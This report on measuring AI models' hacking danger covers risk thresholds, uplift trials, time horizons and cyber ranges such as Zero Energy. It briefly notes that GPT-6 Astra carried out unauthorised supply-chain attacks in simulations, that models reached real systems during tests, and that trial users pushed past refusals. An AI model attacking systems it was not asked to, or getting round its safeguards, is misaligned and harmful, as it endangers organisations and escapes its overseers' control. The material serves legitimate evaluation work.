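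Thresholds can also be set in the wrong place. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the High level "pretty vague" and worried about its focus on automation, since AI could greatly help human hackers before it automated their work. The critic also thought the Critical level sounded "extremely high". OpenAI's models reached it less than a year and a half after the company published that version, so a level that looks remote can still be worth defining early.

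*Toward Risk Thresholds* raised a related concern in January 2026, that companies were paying too much attention to new and extreme threats. The researchers considered the automated takeover of a fully patched network unlikely at the time and feared that companies would overlook gradual improvements in common attacks such as phishing. Their view of network takeovers now looks doubtful, given the results on the AI Security Institute's network. Their concern about common attacks still applies, because a model that made phishing emails much more convincing could harm a lot of people without crossing most of the thresholds in the table.

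### Few numbers

In other dangerous industries, companies are often expected to state how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether AI companies do this. It graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept. Any of them could have scored 54% by matching the best existing practice on every criterion.

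The researchers graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They gave credit for making a commitment without judging its quality, and some of the scoring was subjective. Their grading standard came from earlier work by some of the same people. The grades cover all the catastrophic risks in the frameworks, so they don't show how well a company handles hacking in particular. But the finding about risk tolerance fits the table above, where no company gives a probability.

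Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a company might commit to blocking 99% of harmful requests in testing once a model can exploit a third of the flaws in a given test. Outsiders could then check whether the company had met this commitment, and would notice if it later lowered the figure to 90%. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

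A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, set one threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. In its first framework, a draft from 2023, OpenAI suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the speed of important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds* notes that the reason is unknown. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but at the time of the paper it had not said how capable at hacking a model would have to be to cause one.

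Numbers of this kind also need a baseline. Suppose three models come out one after another, and each cuts the cost of finding a zero-day to a third of what it was with the previous model. None achieves a tenfold reduction over its predecessor, but together they cut that cost by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that comparing each model with earlier AI can make a growing danger look like normal progress. Stelling and colleagues have a similar concern about companies that measure their risk against their competitors', because all of them could lower their standards together.

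Still, comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for some decisions. If attackers can download an equally capable model for free, keeping a new one private prevents little harm. A developer could report both comparisons, one with the tools available today and one with the tools available before AI.

### Likelihood and defences

A capability threshold does not account for who will use a model or how quickly people will fix the software it can attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds* argues that the same ability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. It also objects to strict cut-offs, which group a model that just misses a threshold with one that comes nowhere near it.

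They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain things affect each other. Each item has a probability, and each arrow shows that one item changes the probability of another. When new evidence about one item arrives, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others.

Here is a very small network with invented numbers. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can write exploits for a hospital chain's software. If it can, the chance of a successful attack this year is 10%. If it can't, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is:

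0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The model then passes a hacking test. Models with the ability pass this test 90% of the time, but 30% of those without it also pass, perhaps because they saw the answers in training. The probability that the model has the ability rises from 20% to about 43%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The chance of an attack therefore rises too:

0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 2% ≈ 5.4%

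Now suppose the hospitals start installing fixes faster, which cuts the 10% to 5%. The overall chance falls to about 3.3%, lower than before the test, although the model is just as capable. If the developer had set its limit at 5%, the test result would have put the model over the limit and the faster fixes would have brought it back under. Under a capability threshold, only the test result would have counted.

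The probabilities are hard to estimate. A real network would require many more of them, based on incident records, tests and expert opinion, and some would be little better than guesses. A result of 5.4% can then look much more exact than it is. The earlier attempt to estimate hacking risk from test scores had the same problem, using two tests as proxies for every factor.

The researchers demonstrate the method on phishing without proposing a definitive threshold, and they expect early networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. Even a rough network could help identify which guess matters most. In the hospital example, the developer would learn that the speed of fixes affects the answer about as much as the test result does.

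### Judgement from several kinds of evidence

AI developers' main reply to these objections is that no single test or number can settle whether a model is too dangerous. The Forum advises judging from several tests and other sources of evidence together. It suggests checking whether a model does much better than existing resources at planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a network, and attacking hardened targets without human help.

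Combining methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers to a published challenge, which isn't possible with a zero-day that nobody has found. A simulated network is more realistic than a single challenge but often has no defenders. Experts who probe a model by hand can notice things that an automated test would miss, though another team may get different results. Some developers also run controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people. A conclusion supported by all these methods is much more reliable than one based on a single score.

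This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single pass mark, but a less convincing reason for not saying in advance what combination of results would count. The Forum admits that this combination remains unclear. Without a rule set in advance, a company that wants to release a model can give more weight to the reassuring results, and outsiders will struggle to show that this was wrong.

Independent checks inside the companies could help, but Stelling and colleagues found few. Seven of the 12 companies got no credit for involving internal auditors, and most had not documented a senior executive in charge of risk. From outside, California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague thresholds add to the problem, because it is hard to prove that a company ignored a "significant" danger if nobody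 has defined the word.

A company can also make its judgement easier to check by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says that it is working towards them, but that making them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI ability brings its own complications.

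## Uplift: what a model adds to what an attacker could already do

Measuring uplift, which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all mention in their danger thresholds, takes two results:

uplift = what attackers achieve with the model − what they achieve without it

Suppose a model working alone solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If attackers solve 75% of the tasks without the model and 85% with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If they solve 5% without it and 85% with it, the uplift is 80 points. The model's score is the same in both cases, so we can't work out the uplift from that score alone.

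A model's score can also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on a simulated company network. On its own, the agent produced 22 valid security findings in the outer part of the network but never got into the internal part. When 20 human testers used the same agent, 13 of them got in, compared with 3 of 20 testers who worked without AI.

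### Choosing the people, the task and the comparison

An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the attackers were, what they tried to do, what they had instead of the model, and what the researchers measured. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had worked on uplift studies in hacking, biology and other fields, and found that each of these choices causes problems (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

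Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. Results also depend on participants' experience with AI, since someone who has never used a chatbot may get little help from it at first and much more after six months of practice.

An uplift trial has to test a task narrow enough to study, so finding no uplift on that task is only weak evidence about others. A model that doesn't help people break into a web server might still help them write phishing emails.

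Uplift depends on what the model is compared with, and several comparisons are reasonable. Comparing it with a search engine shows how much AI has changed hacking overall. Comparing it with existing hacking tools shows whether it helps someone who can already download ready-made exploits. Comparing it with an older or freely available model shows what the new model adds. A model could provide a large uplift over a search engine but almost none over a freely available model.

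Researchers can measure uplift by whether an attack succeeds, how long it takes or how much it costs. If a model helps an expert break into a network in one day instead of ten, it saves nine days but doesn't change whether the attack succeeds.

The comparison can also go wrong during the trial. The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers guarded against this by supplying participants with laptops and phones for eight weeks and blocking every known AI tool for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. The model can also change. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests while the expert's team was preparing a hacking study.

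### Meta's experiment in 2024

For the release of its Llama 3 models, Meta ran an early experiment of this kind with 62 employees, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Half were hacking experts, and the rest had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on a challenge from the training site Hack The Box with only a search engine, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B, the largest of the new models. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

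With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole challenge in either hour.

Everyone worked without the model first, which makes the results hard to interpret. People could apply what they had learned to the second challenge, which would make the model look more useful than it was. On the other hand, some may have been rushing to a meeting by then. The "novices" were also technical staff at a software company, so real beginners might have got different results. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much.

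### RAND's trial

The AI Security Institute later commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. A randomly chosen half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Random assignment avoids the main problem with Meta's design because neither group practises first.

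Participants attempted three complete attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the researchers could not distinguish them from chance, but they could not rule out uplift either.

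Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures were not significant either, and they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, so the finishers with and without AI may not have been equally skilled.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. An attacker who got around the safeguards might have gained more.

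The results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two models available in April. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. In one case, a model had an unfair advantage because it built on progress that another model had left on the target.

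RAND inferred that novices could now carry out these attacks, without running a new trial in which novices used Claude Code. The inference is fairly strong because a novice would only have to install the agent and type a request.

### Calculating uplift from one trial

For their trial, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people and sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could not use any AI model. Everyone had eight hours. Most participants had considerable experience, so the trial provides little evidence about novices.

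Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without:

13/20 − 3/20 = 65% − 15% = 50 percentage points

With so few people, luck could have affected this figure a lot. A standard formula gives the approximate 95% margin of error, ignoring the pairing:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.26

The true uplift for similar people on a similar network is therefore probably between 24 and 76 points. The AI almost certainly helped, but the trial can't show whether it helped moderately or a great deal.

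If only 7 people with AI had got in, instead of 13, the uplift would have been 20 points, close to what RAND found for novices on its easiest attack. The margin of error would still have been 26 points, so the researchers could not have ruled out an uplift of zero. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people.

The researchers used only one network and one model, a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. The size of the uplift also depends on which outcome is measured. People with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, nearly three times the 5.6 averaged by people without it, while more than four times as many people with AI got inside. The highest individual score still went to someone working without AI.

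### Capture-the-flag scores as a shortcut

Running a new trial for every model would be slow and expensive, because researchers would have to recruit new participants each time. Capture-the-flag challenges are much easier to repeat. An AI agent can attempt them alone, and it succeeds if it retrieves the hidden text.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses scores on these challenges as its measure of uplift. Its agents, which worked without human participants, solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

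These scores measure what the agents can do. We can treat them as uplift only if we assume that attackers would do about as well with the model as it does alone, and would solve almost nothing without it.

The first assumption fails when people can't use a model to its full ability. At an in-person hacking competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks, while experts gave more technical detail and got better results. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testers used an agent to reach a network that the agent had not reached alone.

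The second assumption is usually wrong for experts, who can solve many challenges themselves. It can also be wrong for novices if they can download a working exploit.

Both assumptions were reasonable when RAND gave its old challenges to Claude Code. The agent needed little help, and RAND's earlier trial had shown that people almost never completed the harder challenges without it, so its success was good evidence of uplift. As agents become easier to use, their scores on these challenges may become a better guide to uplift for novices, if someone has measured what novices can do on their own. But Sperisen and colleagues warn that models may soon do so well on the challenges that the scores are no longer informative.

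### The dispute over Mythos Preview's finds

Comparing a model with its rivals matters most when a company is deciding whether to restrict it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available.

Stanislav Fort argued in April 2026 that much of Mythos Preview's ability was already available. He had a commercial interest in the question because he founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small or cheap models the piece of FreeBSD code in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one small model recovered the main steps of the reasoning and another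 got part of the way. Press reports followed, including The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

Fort thinks the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model. He argues that a company could find more bugs by running a cheap model over every file than by running an expensive one over a few.

The main reply is that recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that the small models received very detailed context, including which code to examine. Fort had already acknowledged this, calling his results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. In reply, he pointed to AISLE's record of finding unknown flaws in real software, which he said matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos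 Preview's. That record is good evidence for AISLE's system but weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

A reader suggested also testing the models on the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed. Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. The table also gives his grades for their answers on OpenBSD.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
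|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

Three of the six models never identified the fixed code as safe, so their success on the original code is much less impressive. They did describe the right flaw, so their answers weren't pure guesswork, but anyone using them to search a whole operating system would face a huge number of false alarms. Fort agrees, and sees this as another reason the surrounding system matters.

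The gap is clearer for exploits. Fort's models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none produced Mythos Preview's method for fitting a large exploit into a small space. Some suggested alternatives, which he did not test. NIST later tested Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2, on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. It failed to run arbitrary code using any of them, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20.

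Fort therefore makes a good case that cheap models can analyse a suspicious piece of code, which is useful to defenders. He has not shown that an attacker with only those models could have found the FreeBSD flaw and turned it into a working exploit. The flaw had remained in public code for 17 years, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing where to look.

### The same find as a bug and as uplift

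The FreeBSD flaw adds one to a count of vulnerabilities found, whichever model finds it. This is reasonable for the maintainers, who have one more flaw to fix.

The bug's value as evidence of uplift depends on what Mythos Preview is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang has a 1% chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw within a month without AI, a 10% chance with the best free model, and a 30% chance with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's uplift is then 29 percentage points over no AI and 20 points over the free model. If the free model improved until it also gave the gang a 30% chance, Mythos Preview's uplift over it would fall to zero, but the bug count would still be one.

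### Novices, experts and large numbers of attackers

Studies disagree about who gains most from AI. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, though the evidence was weak. Hack The Box found the opposite in a three-day competition with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams made large gains, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The competition was not a controlled trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

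Task difficulty could explain some of the disagreement. On an easy task, experts succeed anyway, so only novices have much room to improve. On a very hard one, novices may fail even with AI, while experts get just enough help to succeed. A trial with only one level of difficulty could therefore be misleading about which group AI helps more.

For experts, the main gain may be time saved. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said models such as Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. The year was the company's estimate, made without a control group, and its figure also covered OpenAI's models.

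A model could also give many weak attackers a little help. The Frontier Model Forum treats this case as an open question. Suppose 10,000 beginners try to break into companies each year, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The uplift per person is only 0.2 percentage points, but the number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 30.

Ordinary trials have too few participants to reliably detect a difference this small. Researchers would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Among the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, the median had 110 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000.

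A trial also leaves out people who would never have tried hacking without AI, because every participant has already agreed to try. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI had the same effect outside the trial and the number of beginners doubled to 20,000, successful attacks would rise from 30 to 60 a year.

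## Autonomy: how much of an attack a model completes without a person

Someone with no hacking skills can attack a company only if the model does almost all the work. The less a model depends on a person, the less skill that person needs and the more attacks they can run at once.

Autonomy is how much of a task a model completes without human direction. In the spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, the AI did most of the tactical work. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level describes the highest degree of autonomy, where a model needs only "a high level desired goal".

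### Autonomy, difficulty, speed and uplift

Autonomy depends on how much planning and decision-making a system takes over from a person. The time it runs unattended is a poor measure of this. A fuzzer can run for weeks without anyone touching it, but it doesn't plan anything. It can't decide to give up on the program it is testing and try the company's email server because that looks more promising.

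A task can be difficult without requiring much autonomy. Spotting a subtle flaw in one piece of code may take great expertise, but it is a single task. An attack on a company may consist of many easier tasks, each depending on the one before.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* shows how these easier tasks can add up. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, scores how hard an attack would be for people. Testers score each step, usually from 0 to 10, and give the whole attack a separate score for planning and coordination. The total is:

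difficulty = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps, and ln is the natural logarithm. Irregular applied this formula to a ten-step attack modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, which a newcomer to security research could manage. The whole attack scored 5.4, which would take an experienced researcher. Planning accounted for 0.84 of the 5.4, and the steps accounted for the rest. The scores are subjective, and the weight on planning is Irregular's current best estimate.

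Speed is also separate from autonomy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Both did it without human help, so GPT-6.2 Astra was faster but not more autonomous.

A model can provide a lot of uplift without much autonomy. For example, the agent that Yu and colleagues tested could not get into the internal network alone but helped many testers do so. A fully autonomous model, meanwhile, might give little uplift to a government hacking unit. Liu and colleagues treat uplift and autonomy as separate dangers. In their uplift scenario, AI collaborates with people and makes sophisticated attacks easier for them. In their autonomy scenario, it carries out the attack itself, from the first reconnaissance to the final objective.

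### Time horizons

One way to measure autonomy is to find the longest task a model can complete alone. "Longest" refers to the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. The research organisation METR uses this method for software engineering, and others have adapted it to hacking:

1. Testers collect tasks of different lengths and time experts on them, or estimate how long an expert would take.
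2. They run the model on each task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This is its time horizon.

A common form of the curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. On a 30-minute task, t ÷ h is 0.25, so the success rate is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. The same model therefore has a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate and 30 minutes at 80%, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

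The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a success rate of 80%. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

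AISI then fitted a trend to the best models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would increase the horizon almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

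Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The study put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. These results are good evidence that autonomy is increasing quickly, though all three use the same basic method and would share its weaknesses.

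The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model hardly ever fails, testers can't see where its success rate starts to fall, so they can't locate its horizon. This is an example of saturation, which happens when models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

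The token limit was partly a way around this problem. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit lets AISI compare old and new models, but the results understate what the new ones can do.

Expert time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy. A task may take a person all day because they have to read thousands of lines of code, which a model can do in minutes. Other tasks are quick for people but hard for AI. Even a long task of this kind takes place in one small system, so it doesn't show whether a model can move through a company's network.

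### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can safely run a multi-step attack. AISI has experts build a network of computers and services with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain. A model might find a password on one computer, use it to log in to a second, and find information there that lets it reach a third. Testers can count how many steps the model completes or how often it finishes the whole attack. These measures can differ a lot, since a model that always gets stuck on step 30 of 32 completes a high average number of steps but never finishes the attack.

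"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the gap between the two models could easily be luck. On AISI's hardest single tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder notes was within the margin of error.

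By the summer, The Last Ones was almost too easy to test the best models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full attack.

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for corporate work, management and research. The network has no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no password for it, and its goal is to take control of the Windows computers in the research section.

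| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

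How the two successful models got in is also evidence of autonomy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model had to work out its own route through Zero Energy, whereas on a range with a planted route it can succeed by recognising a series of familiar weaknesses.

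A single range also reveals little about models that always fail or always succeed on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't distinguish it from a much weaker model, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't show how difficult a network it could handle. Testing on several ranges gives a fuller picture. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three newer ranges with stronger security than the early ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 on those three, but neither completed AISI's hardest range.

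### Irregular's CyScenarioBench

A model that fails on a range may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may have the skills but lose track of a long plan. AISI's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test that could. Irregular starts with a real attack and works out what decisions the attackers faced and what limited them. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated organisation around the tree and tests models at three levels:

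- **Task:** a single skill, such as adjusting a piece of attack code.
- **Path:** a series of steps along one branch of the tree.
- **Campaign:** the whole attack, with several possible routes and incomplete information.

A model may be able to extract a password from a recorded meeting and to log in to a server with a password, yet fail when an attack requires both. In that case, the problem is probably not a missing skill. Irregular also records how models go wrong, for example by taking the wrong branch, continuing down a dead end, or acting as though a failed step had worked.

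The simulated organisations include features that many ranges lack. Simulated employees respond to attempts to trick them, and how careful they are depends on their job. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker does. Some of the information a model finds is useless.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check how realistic they are. Irregular acknowledges that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are still rough. The test also doesn't fully cover attacks in which several AI agents work together.

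In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The second figure matters more for a criminal who can keep trying new companies and needs to succeed only occasionally. For a spy with one particular target, the average matters more, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders and the spy may not get a second chance.

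### Missing defenders and other simplifications

The main objection to cyber ranges is that hardly anyone defends them. On AISI's early ranges, a model could set off any number of alarms without consequences. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack.

This probably makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against a company with a good security team. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on several simulated networks, found that models could alter their attack code to get past a computer's defences, but doing so left warning signs that a defender could have acted on. Irregular's separate tests of evading detection support the same conclusion, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite improving on most other tests.

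But many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and some have no security staff at all, so a range without defenders may be fairly realistic for them. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to tests, and AISI said in May that it was working on this.

Other problems also made Zero Energy easier than intended. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in defences because it worked poorly in the simulation. A fault in the range's router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The perfect scores therefore don't show how often the models would have completed the attack as AISI designed it.

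Some simplifications made the attack harder. The network was small, with no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems, which often give attackers a way into real companies. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services most companies rely on, but it is difficult to say whether that made the attack harder or easier.

### Budgets and tools

A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. On its early ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models would probably have got further with more. Newer models gained the most from larger token budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens to break into Zero Energy, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon test.

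That cost $168, which even a small-time criminal could afford. A model that fails within a limited budget may succeed for an attacker willing to spend ten times as much. The software around the model also affects how well it does, and AISI kept that software simple in its time-horizon tests.

Fixed limits are still useful for comparing models, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that testers spent more. For judging danger, raising the budget until results stop improving makes more sense. *AgentCyberRange* also found that results varied a lot between runs, so testers need to run repeated attempts as well as long ones.

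### Who chooses the goal

Even in the most autonomous tests, a person sets the model's goal. On Zero Energy, AISI told the models to retrieve a coded version of one administrator's password. The models didn't have to choose a company, decide what was worth stealing or work out how to profit from it.

This is a fairly small problem if the worry is criminal misuse, since a criminal can supply the goal. But the goal on Zero Energy was narrower than most criminals' goals. Someone who wants a ransom would also need the model to find valuable files, copy or lock them, and perhaps negotiate with the victim.

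A range is less informative if the worry is that a model will attack someone without being told to, because it shows whether the model could carry out such an attack but not whether it would start one. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that these are separate questions.

AISI tests the second question separately. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software or services that other people rely on. An ability test is designed to keep a model's willingness from affecting the result, so AISI turned off the models' hacking safeguards for Zero Energy. Otherwise, a very capable model might have refused and scored zero.

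A low score on a range also gives little reassurance about how a model will behave. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which takes far less skill than breaking into Zero Energy.

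## Found vulnerabilities as evidence that a threshold was crossed

In 2026 two AI companies each restricted a new model, partly because of the vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September. Each company had to base its conclusion about the model's danger on a set of flaws and exploits.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

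Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, mainly because the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, an ability attackers could also use. At the launch of Project Glasswing, the company reported that the model had identified thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major browser.

Anthropic held the model back because of its hacking ability, but stated in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company's assessment under that policy covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

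Anthropic relied on real software partly because its older tests had become too easy. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark, and the model succeeded every time.

The company worried more about exploits than about bugs. When monitoring the model's users, it classed finding vulnerabilities as "dual use", where harmless use is common, and writing exploits as "high risk dual use".

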